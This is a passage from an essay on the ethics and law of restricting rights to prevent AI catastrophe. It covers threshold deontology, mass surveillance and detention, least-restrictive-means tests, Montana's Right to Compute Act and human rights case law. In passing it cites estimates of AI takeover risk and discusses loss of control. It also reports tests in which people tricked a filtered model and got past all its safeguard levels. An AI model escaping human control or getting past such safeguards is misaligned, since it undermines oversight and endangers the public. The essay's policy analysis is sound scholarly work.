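A defender can reply that many real distinctions have blurred edges. Heaps of sand exist even though nobody can say which grain turns a pile into a heap. This answers the tourist example, but not Alexander's deeper complaint that thresholds are alien to deontology and that its defenders add them only to escape devastating counterexamples. That leaves unexplained why numbers matter at a million lives if they don't matter at a thousand. *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, in a 2018 volume edited by Hurd, takes up this complaint.

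The most natural explanation for why a right yields to a large enough harm is that the amount of harm mattered all along, and the right outweighed it until the threshold was reached. This makes the threshold much less mysterious, but it also makes the right look like one more consideration to be weighed, though a very heavy one. Cook defends the threshold view against a similar worry, that it is really a kind of pluralism about values. This may not matter much for policy, because a right that yields only to enormous harms still rules out most of the rights-violating measures governments might want to take.

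The answer also suggests that different rights have different thresholds. Most of the literature concerns killing and torture, and opening someone's letters is far less serious than either. If it takes a million lives to justify torturing the girl, it might take only a few to justify reading her letters.

### Certain catastrophes and small chances

Moore's threshold is easiest to apply when everyone knows what will happen, but nobody knows what will happen with AI. It would be absurd to count only catastrophes that are certain, or nearly certain, to happen without the measure, because then a 50% chance of human extinction would not justify opening a single letter.

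Another option is to compare the threshold with the expected number of deaths a measure would prevent, but this has the opposite problem. If the threshold is 1,000 lives, a measure reaches it with a one-in-eight-million reduction in the chance that AI kills all eight billion people. Almost anything with some connection to AI safety might do that, so the constraint would rule out little.

Danks (2014), in *A Modern Pascal's Wager for Mass Electronic Surveillance*, compares this kind of reasoning to Pascal's argument for living piously. Pascal thought that if heaven is infinitely good, any chance of God's existence makes piety worthwhile. Similarly, if an attack would be bad enough, any chance of one seems to justify mass surveillance, wherever the threshold lies. Danks objects that the stakes are finite and the drawbacks of surveillance are hard to measure. He adds that surveillance might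 not lower the risk, because it could provoke resentment or give analysts so many false leads that they would do better to watch fewer people.

The fact that the stakes are finite matters less for extinction than for terrorism, because eight billion lives will outweigh most harms. The doubt about whether surveillance lowers the risk matters just as much in both cases. At odds of one in eight million, nobody could tell a measure that slightly lowers the chance of extinction from one that slightly raises it. Danks concludes only that defenders of mass surveillance need evidence about the details, not that mass surveillance is wrong.

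A more sensible rule would require the danger to be vast and reasonably likely, with, say, at least a 5% chance of happening. This would exclude far-fetched dangers, but it raises a version of the skier problem. Fifty independent dangers, each with a 1% chance of killing everyone, would all fall below the minimum, although together they would have about a 40% chance of killing everyone. The reply by Aboodi and colleagues doesn't help, because each potential victim faces all fifty dangers herself. A threshold deontologist should therefore look at the total risk people face and ask whether a particular measure would make a real difference to it.

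Two people could agree on the threshold and still disagree about whether AI meets it, because estimates of the risk differ. If a measure cuts the risk by a tenth, then by Christiano's one-year estimate of 10% it has a 1% chance of preventing a takeover, while by the expert panel's estimate for 2030 it has a 0.03% chance of preventing a catastrophe.

### Whose liberty, and whose security?

Some people think rights are weighty interests that a government should balance against others. The judge Richard Posner, whom Macdonald (2009) discusses in *The Unbalanced Imagery of Anti-Terrorism Policy*, would expand or contract a right until any further change would do more harm than good, counting effects on both liberty and safety. In principle, a balancer can handle uncertainty by multiplying each harm by its probability, but in practice the verdict depends entirely on numbers that nobody knows.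 A right that gives way whenever upholding it would do more harm than good also fails Kutz's test, and it seems to add nothing to an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Jeremy Waldron examined the image of a balance between liberty and security in his essay *Security and Liberty*, reprinted in *Civil Rights and Security* (2017). People usually reason that the attacks showed liberty to be riskier than they had thought, so they should give up some of it to bring the risk back down. Waldron points out that they could also keep their liberty and accept more risk, which would take courage. This option is attractive when people are risking their own lives, but less so when a catastrophe would also kill others who would rather have been safe.

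Waldron also asks who gives up the liberty and who gets the security. At an airport, every passenger goes through the scanner and every passenger is safer, so the people who give up some liberty also gain security. He contrasts this with a passenger who sees some Muslim men praying before a flight and complains until the airline removes them. The other passengers may feel safer, but the men who lose their liberty get nothing in return. Waldron thinks rights exist largely to limit what a majority may ask of a few people for everyone else's sake, as in this second case.

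Sometimes the few lose security as well. In July 2005 London police were following a policy meant to make Londoners safer when they shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent Brazilian electrician whom they had mistaken for a terrorist suspect. In *Safety and security*, Waldron asks why a government should maximise total security regardless of who gets it, instead of guaranteeing everyone a minimum.

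An unequal burden can also suggest that the burden is unnecessary. Macdonald describes a British law that let the government detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. In 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the power was incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. The government was managing the threat from British suspects without indefinite detention, so the judges doubted that it needed to detain the foreign ones.

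Among AI measures, scanning every user's messages is closer to the airport case. Recording where key researchers are and whom they work for is closer to the removal of the praying men, since a few people carry the burden for everybody. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers would be tracked for doing risky work, while the men had done nothing risky.

### Jailing people on a 1% suspicion

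Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* describes a much harsher measure than the panopticon. Without universal surveillance, he writes, a frightened state might jail anyone who, based on "unreliable indicators", had a greater than 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. He predicts that after a few great cities lay in ruins, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, though he doesn't recommend this.

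Suppose every plotter would succeed, and would kill a million people. The table shows what one detention achieves at different levels of suspicion.

| Chance that the detainee is a plotter | Expected lives saved per detention | Innocent detainees per plotter |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 9 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 999 |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 999,999 |

Everyone over Bostrom's cut-off has more than a 1% chance of being a plotter, so each detention saves over ten thousand lives in expectation, but up to 99 in 100 detainees could be innocent. If one person in a million worldwide were a plotter and the state caught all 8,000 of them, it could also hold up to 792,000 innocent people.

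The bottom row describes someone the police pick at random. Jailing her saves one life in expectation, so if prison is less bad than death, the expected benefit to others outweighs the harm to her too. A consequentialist would reply that jailing people at random would wreck society, and that there are much better ways to catch plotters. That is true, but it means that the only reasons not to jail her are the side effects and the better options, and that her innocence counts only as a low probability of guilt.

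Someone who thinks the right not to be jailed while innocent is absolute would reject the policy, even with a generous cut-off for certainty. A balancer would probably accept it, unless the side effects were terrible. A threshold deontologist's verdict depends on whether she considers one detention or the whole policy, because a single detention has about a 1% chance of preventing a massacre, while a thousand are almost certain to prevent at least one. If ten thousand expected lives are enough to meet her threshold, she can approve even a single detention. If the threshold also requires the catastrophe to be nearly certain, she can approve only the whole policy, and must then tell each detainee that he is being jailed for belonging to a group.

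### Emergencies in dreamland

Henry Shue's work on torture gives another reason to be careful with such examples. In the standard case, as Scheppele describes it in *Hypothetical Torture in the "War on Terrorism"*, a terrorist has hidden a nuclear bomb in Manhattan, and the police have caught him with only hours left. Shue (2006), in *Torture in Dreamland*, objects that this case is idealised, because the police have the right man, he will tell the truth in time, and nobody will ever torture again. He also objects that it is abstract, because it leaves out the institution that would have to train torturers and keep them in practice. Even if torture were justifiable in the imagined case, it wouldn't follow that a real government should prepare to use it.

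Scheppele adds that once people accept a single exception because of the imagined case, they start arguing about how bad the consequences must be to justify one. If the consequence is extinction, they have little left to argue about, because no consequence seems worse.

The 1% example has similar flaws. It assumes that the probability is right, that the attack would succeed and that prison would stop it. It also leaves out the agency that would estimate the probabilities. Its officials would have good reason to estimate too high, since a plotter they missed would destroy a city and some of them would probably lose their jobs, whereas an innocent detainee could never prove that he wouldn't have attacked.

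Extreme cases are still a fair test of whether a principle has exceptions, and Uwe Steinhoff, another threshold deontologist, uses them against absolutists. According to an absolutist's review of *On the Ethics of Torture* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he defends torture only in narrow circumstances, mainly self-defence. An argument from self-defence needs an attacker, so it wouldn't justify jailing the 99 innocent people. People who fear AI can also reasonably say that they are worried about real companies, not an imaginary bomb. Shue's reply is that they then need evidence about what a real measure would do when run by the officials actually in charge of it.

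### What innocent people may owe

The people a catastrophe would kill have rights too. In *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)* (2009), Waldron considers the idea, from Shue's earlier book *Basic Rights*, that people can't enjoy any rights without security. If so, protecting people from death is a way of taking rights seriously. But Waldron argues in *Safety and security* that this wouldn't give security absolute priority. It would be perverse to devote all our resources to a condition for enjoying rights and none to the rights themselves. A right to protection also doesn't include a right to every means of protection, just as a man with kidney failure has a claim to treatment but not to a stranger's kidney.

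Even so, this reply seriously weakens the claim that the only case for a measure is the total good it does. Suppose the measure that cuts a 1% risk of extinction by a tenth requires only an identity check before renting a large amount of compute. The extra safety is worth more to each person than avoiding the check. This conclusion doesn't depend on adding up benefits across different people, so Nozick's point about separate lives is no objection to it.

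Detention is different. If one suspect has a 1% chance of destroying a city, jailing him raises each resident's chance of survival by one percentage point. For someone with forty years left to live, that is about five more months of life on average. The suspect, who is probably innocent, might lose ten years. The city's claim is stronger than his only if the gains of a million residents are added together. But with a hundred such suspects, each resident would face about a 63% chance of death and could reasonably say that her own claim was stronger than any one suspect's.

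So what innocent people owe one another matters as well as the size of each person's claim. Courts make witnesses testify and citizens serve on juries. Health officials quarantine travellers who have met someone with a dangerous disease, even though most of them are healthy. If a man on a pier refuses to throw a lifebelt to a drowning child, a passer-by may take it from him, because the passer-by is only enforcing a duty the man already had.

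Such duties have limits. The man on the pier has to give up the lifebelt, but few people think he has to give up a leg. Quarantine is acceptable partly because it lasts only a few weeks. Ten years in prison is far more than a person wrongly under suspicion owes to strangers, so the state could defend it only by arguing that the catastrophe had passed the threshold.

Innocent detainees' complaint is that the state treats them as dangerous when they probably aren't, and makes them bear the burden of everyone else's safety. They are not exactly being used as a means, because the city would be just as safe if they had never existed. The man the official punishes to calm the mob is more clearly used as a mere means, since the plan depends on his suffering. An AI policy would also use someone as a mere means if it ruined one harmless developer to frighten the others, or silenced a researcher's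 accurate criticism to keep the public calm.

Most of the measures do neither of these things. Identity checks for large cloud customers and inspections of data centres require fairly modest contributions. Automated scanning of messages may be modest too, if people see the messages only when there are strong grounds. Wearing Bostrom's tag for life is not a modest contribution, even though the burden at any given moment is small. A ban on publishing might have no effect on most scientists but end one scientist's career. Fairness then seems to require compensation, as Nozick thought it did for people barred from risky activities.

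Losing privacy is not fatal, and people can recover from many intrusions if the state stops in time. This is a good reason to set a lower threshold for surveillance than for prison. Bostrom mentions two milder alternatives to jailing people on a 1% suspicion. One is to keep them away from the equipment and materials they would need for an attack, and the other is to make only people on a list wear the surveillance tag. Most of them would hardly notice a ban on buying a DNA synthesiser, although a biologist would, but the tag would monitor all of them even at home.

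## The least restrictive means

The legal requirement of least restrictive means rules out a measure if another would achieve the aim at least as well while limiting rights less. For example, if keeping suspects away from DNA synthesisers would protect a city as well as jailing them, the state has no good reason to jail them, wherever the threshold for catastrophe lies.

Let e(M) be how far a measure M achieves the aim, and r(M) how much it limits rights. M fails the least restrictive means test if there is a feasible alternative N with e(N) ≥ e(M) and r(N) < r(M).

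The least restrictive means test is different from weighing a measure's benefits against its harms. Bostrom's surveillance tag might save millions of lives in expectation and still fail the test, because inspecting data centres, which is less intrusive, might save just as many. A hidden camera in an office kitchen could pass if nothing milder would catch whoever is stealing the milk. Rejecting the camera requires balancing, because someone has to judge that stopping the theft doesn't justify the intrusion.

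The requirement can rule out the cheaper of two equally effective measures. Suppose software that scans everyone's messages costs $1 million a year, and investigators with warrants would catch the same attackers for $20 million. The software fails the test because the investigators would read far fewer innocent people's messages. In practice this has limits, since no court would make a state spend its whole budget to avoid a small intrusion.

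### Cable television and driving licences

American courts apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, to most laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government must show that such a law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, which includes using the least restrictive means.

*United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000) concerned sex channels whose pictures sometimes leaked through to homes that hadn't paid for them. Congress had told cable companies to scramble these channels completely or show them only at night. The same statute already required the companies to block any channel at a household's request. The Supreme Court struck down the broader rule by five votes to four, because blocking on request might have been enough if the companies had advertised it properly. Fewer than one subscriber in 200 had asked for blocking. The government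 took this as evidence that blocking on request didn't work, but the majority thought parents might not have known about the option, or might not have had a problem with leaking pictures. The government had to prove that the alternative would be ineffective.

Canadian courts use a similar test called minimal impairment, but they give legislators more leeway. In *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009), Alberta wanted a photograph of every licensed driver in a facial recognition database to prevent identity fraud. The Hutterites, a Christian community who believe the Bible forbids them to be photographed, offered to carry licences without photos, marked as invalid for identification. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled against them by four votes to three. The majority held that an alternative needn't match the original measure but must achieve the aim "in a real and substantial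 manner", which an exemption would not. The dissenters thought an exemption would make little difference to fraud prevention. They noted that about 250 Hutterites had used licences without photos, while more than 700,000 Albertans had no licence and so weren't in the database.

In Canada, a law that passes this test can still fail at the last stage, where judges weigh its benefits against its harms. Human rights courts use a comparable sequence within a wider test of legality, necessity and proportionality. Strict scrutiny in the United States has no separate balancing stage, so judges must settle any trade-off while deciding whether the law is narrowly tailored.

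### When nobody can measure what works

Unlike the households in the *Playboy* case, the pandemics that an AI company's safeguards have prevented can't be counted, so researchers rely on indirect measures. For example, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in 2025 in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks similar to those involved in making a virus. About 5% of those with access to AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial is useful evidence about the models of mid-2025 but weak evidence about today's models, which are much more capable.

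The test requires only ranking the alternatives by effectiveness, which is sometimes possible without measuring how effective each one is. If one inspection scheme includes every check in another and adds more, it is probably at least as effective. But most alternatives for preventing an AI catastrophe act at different points in the chain of events leading to one, so it is hard to say, for example, whether screening DNA orders prevents more deaths than delaying a model.

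The answer also depends on how the government describes its aim. If the aim is to make a catastrophe very unlikely, several measures might achieve it. If the aim is to minimise the risk, any extra intrusion that lowers the risk even slightly becomes necessary, and the requirement rules out almost nothing. Courts should be suspicious of a government that describes its aim in the second way.

### A small loss of protection

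Suppose one measure saves eight million lives in expectation, and a much less intrusive one saves 99% as many. The harsher measure passes the strict version of the test because the milder one doesn't achieve the aim as well. The strict version therefore offers little protection against extreme measures that are even slightly more effective.

Under the Canadian version of the test, the milder measure might be acceptable even though it is slightly less effective. Normally this is sensible, because a legislature can start with the milder measure and tighten it if it fails. Nobody could do that after an extinction, which is a good reason to want a wide margin of safety, but that doesn't make every small reduction in risk worth any intrusion. Here the milder measure would result in 80,000 more deaths in expectation, which is a one in 100,000 chance of death for each person on Earth. That is roughly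 an American's chance of dying on the road in a month. Many people would accept that risk to avoid wearing a camera for life, though this comparison leaves out the future generations that extinction would prevent.

Intrusions can be hard to reverse too, as Sanchez warned about compulsory home cameras, so irreversibility doesn't always favour the harsher measure.

### Who has to prove it

If nobody can measure effectiveness, whoever bears the burden of proof will usually lose. In *Right to compute explained*, Barkley and Chinault put the burden on the government rather than on "every builder, researcher, student, or business". They work at the Abundance Institute, which wants to give emerging technologies more room to develop. They are right that the government can usually gather evidence more easily, and that people shouldn't have to prove they are harmless before using a computer.

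Mark and Scher argue that waiting for evidence, such as a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, may mean acting too late. They note that the United States created its aviation regulator in response to a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon, and reformed financial regulation only after the unemployment caused by the 2008 crisis had peaked.

A reasonable compromise is to require the government to prove only what it could have found out. It can't prove that a milder measure would fail to prevent a pandemic that has never happened, but it can show that it considered the obvious alternatives, tried the easy ones and published the results. It can also let the restriction lapse after a year or two unless the evidence still supports it. Even an emergency order can expire this way, though the compromise wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks the catastrophe might happen next month.

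### A model that could help make a pathogen

Suppose tests show that a new AI model could guide an untrained person through making a virus capable of causing a pandemic. The table lists five responses, roughly from least to most restrictive.

| Response | Right it touches | Who bears the burden | Evidence that it works | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening DNA synthesis and public health | Customers' privacy | Biologists who order DNA, suppliers, taxpayers | Screening catches many dangerous orders, but testers have fooled it; vaccines work but take months | Attackers who make their own DNA; the early months of an outbreak |
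| Refusals built into the model | Access to information | Users with innocent questions, especially biologists | Filters stop most attacks in tests | Open models, new ways of tricking the model |
| Vetted access | Applicants' privacy, equal treatment | Scientists who need the full model, especially those without an employer to vouch for them | Mostly indirect, from the vetting of laboratory staff | Insiders, stolen accounts |
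| Delayed release | Developers' freedom to publish and trade, access to information | The developer and everyone who would use the model | Depends on what defenders do with the time | Rival models, stolen weights |
| Ban on training | Liberty to pursue one's work, freedom of inquiry, arguably speech | Developers, and people who would benefit from better models, such as patients | None from experience | Existing models, small specialised models, secret projects |

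A novice would probably have to buy DNA, and suppliers can compare orders with a list of dangerous sequences. In 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled their test orders for disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. A team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software missed them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Screening has gaps, but suppliers can close many of them without restricting anyone's use of AI.

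Better ventilation, testing of sewage for new viruses and faster vaccine production would help against an attack whichever AI model the attacker used, and against natural outbreaks too. But regulators authorised the first well-tested Covid-19 vaccines almost eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and in the meantime governments told billions of people to stay at home. Relying on public health measures is therefore mild only if they stop an outbreak early. If the outbreak leads to a lockdown, this approach limits liberty far more than stopping chatbots from discussing viruses would.

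Building refusals into the model affects more people but burdens most of them less. Anthropic's researchers reported in early 2025 that a set of filters cut the success rate of attempts to trick its model from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. The filters refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic, or 3.8 million requests in every billion. In a public contest soon afterwards, four people got past all eight levels of the protected system.

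Vetting can make refusals less restrictive, because a biologist who proves who she is and what she is working on can get answers that the public version of a model withholds. It can't do much about trusted people who turn dangerous. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army microbiologist with a security clearance, sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. But someone with his skills would hardly have needed a model's help, so vetting may work better against novices.

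A delay is useful if DNA suppliers use the time to improve their screening, but one developer acting alone can't cause a long delay. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. A ban on training would cover every developer, if states could enforce it, but it wouldn't remove the models that people already have. It would also stop research that has nothing to do with viruses.

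Whether the ban passes the test depends partly on whether the same attackers would get past both milder measures. Nobody knows the real percentages, but suppose refusals stop 90% of would-be attackers, DNA screening stops 90%, and a ban on training stops 95%, with the rest using older models. If the two milder measures fail independently, only 1% of attackers get past both, and the ban is unnecessary. But someone patient enough to trick a model may also be good at disguising a DNA order. If 60% of those who beat the refusals also beat the screening, 6% get through, and the ban protects slightly better because it lets through only 5%.

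Even so, a government that hasn't made every DNA supplier screen its orders would struggle to claim that only a ban on training can prevent this disaster. The British government had the same problem when it detained foreign terrorism suspects but managed without detaining British ones. This argument against a ban is much weaker if the ban is also meant to prevent loss of control, because refusals and DNA screening do little to stop a system pursuing its own goals.

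### Resilience or non-proliferation

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest case for the milder measures in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, much as electricity did, and they oppose non-proliferation policies, which try to limit who can obtain powerful models. They prefer resilience, which means making society better at preventing and absorbing harm regardless of who has the technology.

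Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model often lacks the information to determine whether a request is dangerous. If someone asks for a persuasive email to a company's employees, the model can't determine whether the sender works in marketing or plans to steal passwords, but an email filter can check the sender and the link. The same reasoning favours screening at DNA suppliers, who know exactly what a customer has ordered. They also argue that non-proliferation makes society brittle. It becomes harder to enforce as knowledge spreads and costs fall, and if everyone relies on a few companies to keep their models safe, the rest of society could be unprepared for even a single leak.

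Mark and Scher reply that resilience "may prove impossible" against a system that surpasses general human intelligence. This is a strong objection to relying on resilience against loss of control, because many defences will themselves run on AI, and people could not safely trust them if that AI were out of control. The objection is less convincing for misuse, because defenders can use capable models too, and public health agencies have far more resources than a novice. But the attacker has a time advantage, since a virus copies itself while vaccine makers are still building production lines.

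Narayanan and Kapoor would mostly reject the premise. They argue that intelligence doesn't translate directly into power, and that people can keep control of advanced systems through ordinary means such as auditing, monitoring and limits on what the systems can do. Models have become much more capable since they wrote, which leaves less time to build the resilience they recommend but doesn't refute their claim that society adopts technology slowly.

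Resilience and non-proliferation are compatible, and since most resilience measures restrict people very little, a government has no rights-based reason to delay those measures. The disagreement is about whether resilience is enough. If it is, non-proliferation fails the test of least restrictive means. If capable systems could overwhelm every defence, resilience doesn't achieve the aim, and whether non-proliferation is justified depends on other arguments.

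### Speeding up the defence

Bostrom's preference for slowing dangerous research and speeding up protective research is called differential technological development. In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues write that one technology can reduce the risk from a dangerous one by making it safer, defending against it or replacing it. To defend against engineered viruses, a government could pay for ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air, stockpiles of comfortable respirators, and vaccines that work on whole families of viruses.

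Governments can speed up protective research through grants and prizes, which require no coercion beyond taxation. Slowing dangerous research is more coercive, unless scientists do so voluntarily. A government can speed up protective research without slowing dangerous research, so grants and prizes are an obvious thing to try before licensing or bans.

Defensive work has limits, though. The same work is often both protective and dangerous. Designing a vaccine, for example, can require learning how a virus evades immunity. In AI, Christiano and others developed training from human feedback partly as safety research, but it also helped turn language models into popular products, which drew more money into the field. Defences such as respirators also have to reach people in time. The hardest case is again loss of control, where the main defence would be a reliable way to make very capable systems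 do what people intend. Spending more on research doesn't guarantee that anyone will find it before such systems exist.

### Montana's right to compute

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) contains a version of the least-restrictive-means requirement. It requires state and local restrictions on owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The Act defines such an interest as one of the highest order in protecting the public that the government can't achieve "through less restrictive means". Computational resources include hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning.

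The Act lists four examples of compelling interests, including preventing fraud and dealing with nuisances caused by data centres. Catastrophic AI risk isn't one of them, but the list is open-ended, and the preamble acknowledges fears that powerful computing may endanger public health and safety. Montana could still defend a ban on training pathogen-capable models, but it would have to show that measures such as DNA screening and refusals were not enough. That would be difficult with the evidence now available.

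The Act doesn't affect federal law or bind AI companies, which remain free to refuse requests or vet their users. It is an ordinary statute, so a future legislature could amend it. Its safety requirement is modest. In the cases the Act covers, anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure must write a risk management policy after deploying the system. The bill's amended title shows that legislators substituted this for a requirement that operators be able to shut the AI down.

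Barkley and Chinault want laws to regulate harmful conduct instead of computing capacity. They object to SB 1047, a failed California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of very large models. They concede that its thresholds targeted only the largest developers, but fear a precedent that could one day apply to a family's home server. Their principle works well when the threat of punishment deters people and the harm is small enough to repair afterwards. It is much less effective against someone willing to die in the pandemic he starts, or a developer who accidentally loses control of a system.

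The *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill for state legislators from the conservative group ALEC, contains much the same test. Attempts to pass such a law in New Hampshire have failed so far. The state's House rejected a constitutional amendment in January 2026, after a committee voted 17 to 0 against it, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *CACR6* (2025). A statutory version passed the House in March. Its sponsor, Keith Ammon, compared protecting combinations of logic gates to the First Amendment's protection of the alphabet, according to Business NH Magazine's *‘Right to compute’ bill passes House while proposed data center precautions flop*. But the bill went to interim study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). Legislators have also introduced bills in South Carolina and Ohio, where the Ohio Legislature's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute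 Act* went to a House committee.

So far, disputes over the Montana law have concerned land use. After a company proposed a 5,000-acre data centre in Broadview, more than 7,000 people signed a petition to require approval from two-thirds of county voters for any such project. But county officials weren't sure they could lawfully regulate the data centre, according to *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation* (Vanderby, 2026). "We don't know what we have the power to do," the chair of the county commission said.

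A court may soon clarify this. *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations* (Weiss, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the city of Missoula broadened its definition of a data centre to close what city staff called a loophole. CubCloud AI, a local company that wants to expand, sued on November 4. *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions* (Fairbanks, 2026) quotes the company's lawyers' argument that "blanket restrictions" are not narrowly tailored to preventing noise, light and pollution. The obvious milder alternative is to limit the noise, light and pollution directly, since a city can measure all three. A state defending a ban on training dangerous models would have no comparable way to measure the danger.

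## Legality, necessity and proportionality in human rights law

Under human rights law, a state that limits privacy or speech must use the least restrictive means. It also needs a clear law, a legitimate aim, a benefit large enough to justify the intrusion, and protections against abuse.

### Rights that states may limit

The main global treaty is the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966). Article 17 prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with a person's privacy, family, home or correspondence. It lists no acceptable reasons for interfering, so whether an interference is allowed depends largely on what counts as arbitrary. Under Article 19, on freedom of expression, a state may restrict what people publish or read only by law, and only when necessary to respect other people's rights or reputations, or to protect national security, public order,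 public health or morals.

The Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* (1950), better known as the European Convention on Human Rights, binds 46 states. Article 8 protects private life, home and correspondence, and article 10 protects expression. Both allow interference that has a basis in law and is "necessary in a democratic society" for one of several aims, including national security, public safety and the prevention of crime. Article 10 also lets states license broadcasters and cinemas.

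Unlike the ban on torture, neither of these rights is absolute. A state may limit privacy or expression if it can justify doing so.

Human rights treaties bind states rather than companies, and they bind some states much more than others. Someone who has lost in the national courts of a European Convention country can complain to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments are binding. The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992 but declared that its courts could not apply it directly, and China has signed but not ratified it. This law therefore has the least force in the two countries where it would matter most, because most of the leading AI developers are there. It is still the most widely accepted account of how a government should justify limiting a right.

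### The steps in order

The United Nations' *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985) are the fullest guide to the Covenant's conditions. Thirty-one experts in international law drafted them at a meeting in Sicily in 1984. The principles aren't binding, but they cover most of the steps courts use.

A state may restrict rights only under a law that is clear and accessible, so that people know what officials may do to them. The restriction must also have a legitimate aim. Preventing an AI catastrophe easily qualifies as protecting public safety, which the Siracusa Principles define as protection against danger to people's lives and bodies, or serious damage to their property. National security is narrower, covering only force or threats of force against a nation's existence, territory or independence, so it fits an AI-assisted attack better than a laboratory accident.

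The measure must also be suitable, meaning that it contributes to the aim. The best-known evidence on suitability comes from the US National Security Agency's bulk collection of American phone records, which showed which numbers people called, when, and for how long. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency, investigated the programme with the help of classified briefings. In January 2014 it reported that it had "not identified a single instance" in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation, according to the ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective*. The board split three to two on the report's conclusions. The majority recommended ending the programme, which in its view had shown "only limited value", according to beSpacific's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight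 Board Issues Report on NSA Massive Metadata*.

The board could judge the programme because it had real investigations to check it against. A scheme for preventing an AI catastrophe might have no such investigations, but the state could still plant test cases and count how many the inspectors catch.

A suitable measure must also be necessary, meaning that it uses the least restrictive means. The Siracusa Principles put the burden of justifying a restriction on the state. A necessary measure must still be proportionate in the strict sense, so a court weighs the severity of the intrusion against the reasons for it. People also need safeguards, such as independent oversight and an effective way to complain.

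### The search for sleepers

German police learned that some of the attackers of September 11, 2001 had lived in Germany, and began looking for "sleepers", terrorists who live inconspicuously until it is time to act. They collected records from universities, residents' registration offices and the national register of foreigners, and used computers to pick out Muslim men aged 18 to 40 who were current or former students with ties to mainly Muslim countries.

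In the state of North Rhine-Westphalia alone, the police received about 5.2 million records, of which 11,004 matched. Nearly 32,000 records from across the country went to the federal police, who compared them with other lists, such as those of pilot's licence holders. The search found no sleepers.

A Moroccan student at Duisburg University challenged the search. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 4 April 2006* (2006) accepted that such screening had a legitimate aim. It also found the screening suitable, even though it covered a great many people and yielded little, and necessary, because nothing milder would have been equally effective. The American phone programme might also have met this low standard of suitability. Weak results matter more in the final weighing, because a small contribution to safety can't justify a large intrusion.

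The German search failed at that last stage by six votes to two. The majority held that the police could screen people in this way only in response to a specific (or "concrete") danger, meaning that facts made harm to life or to the security of the state sufficiently likely in the foreseeable future. The general threat of terrorism after September 2001 was not enough. A long-lasting danger, such as sleeper terrorists might pose, could still be specific, but the police would need solid facts to show it.

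Justice Haas argued in dissent that the greater the possible damage, the less probable it has to be before the police may act. The majority accepted a version of this principle but held that the state can't dispense with the requirement of "sufficient probability", however grave the threat. The ruling therefore differs from expected-value reasoning, in which any probability above zero can justify action if the harm is large enough.

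The judges also disagreed about whether the number of people affected matters. For the majority, the millions of records involved weighed against the search. Haas replied that an intrusion is no worse for one person because it also happens to others, and that the police had looked individually at fewer than a hundred people. Aboodi and colleagues argue similarly that each of the two skiers can object only to what might happen to him. If Haas is right, mass screening by computer is easier to defend than the majority thought. But the majority had good reasons to care about the wider effects. People who feel watched may stop using their freedoms, which harms everyone in a democracy, and this search risked stigmatising Muslims.

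The Federal Constitutional Court has continued to require a connection to someone dangerous. Its *Judgment of 1 October 2024* (2024) allows the police to use intrusive covert surveillance on the contacts of a person responsible for a danger only if they could lawfully take comparable measures against that person. By the same reasoning, a general fear that somebody will misuse AI would not justify screening every user of a chatbot, though evidence that a particular group was using one to design a virus might justify screening some users.

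### Bulk interception and secret chats

The European Court of Human Rights has been more permissive. After Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed the scale of British and American surveillance, journalists and campaigners challenged Britain's bulk interception of communications. According to the court's summary, *UK surveillance regime* (2021), the judges held that bulk interception does not in itself violate the Convention, because states face threats from people who are good at avoiding detection. Several campaign groups had asked the court to require reasonable suspicion, but the judges thought this less relevant to a system meant to find unknown threats.

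In *Case of Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights treated interception as a process that becomes more intrusive at each stage. A computer collects and stores messages, then searches them. An analyst then reads some of them, and officials use or share the results. The court required safeguards at every stage and found unanimously that Britain's were inadequate. A government minister, rather than an independent body, had authorised the interception. Warrant applications had left out the categories of search terms. Officials could also search for an identifiable person, for example by email address, without prior internal approval.

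In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), a Telegram user challenged a law that made messaging services store the contents of everyone's messages for six months and help decrypt them. The security services had direct access to the stored messages. Telegram argued that it couldn't decrypt its "secret chats" for a few suspects without weakening encryption for all users, and Russia offered nothing to refute this. The court found a violation of article 8. It held that general access to the contents of messages without sufficient safeguards impairs "the very essence" of the right to private life.

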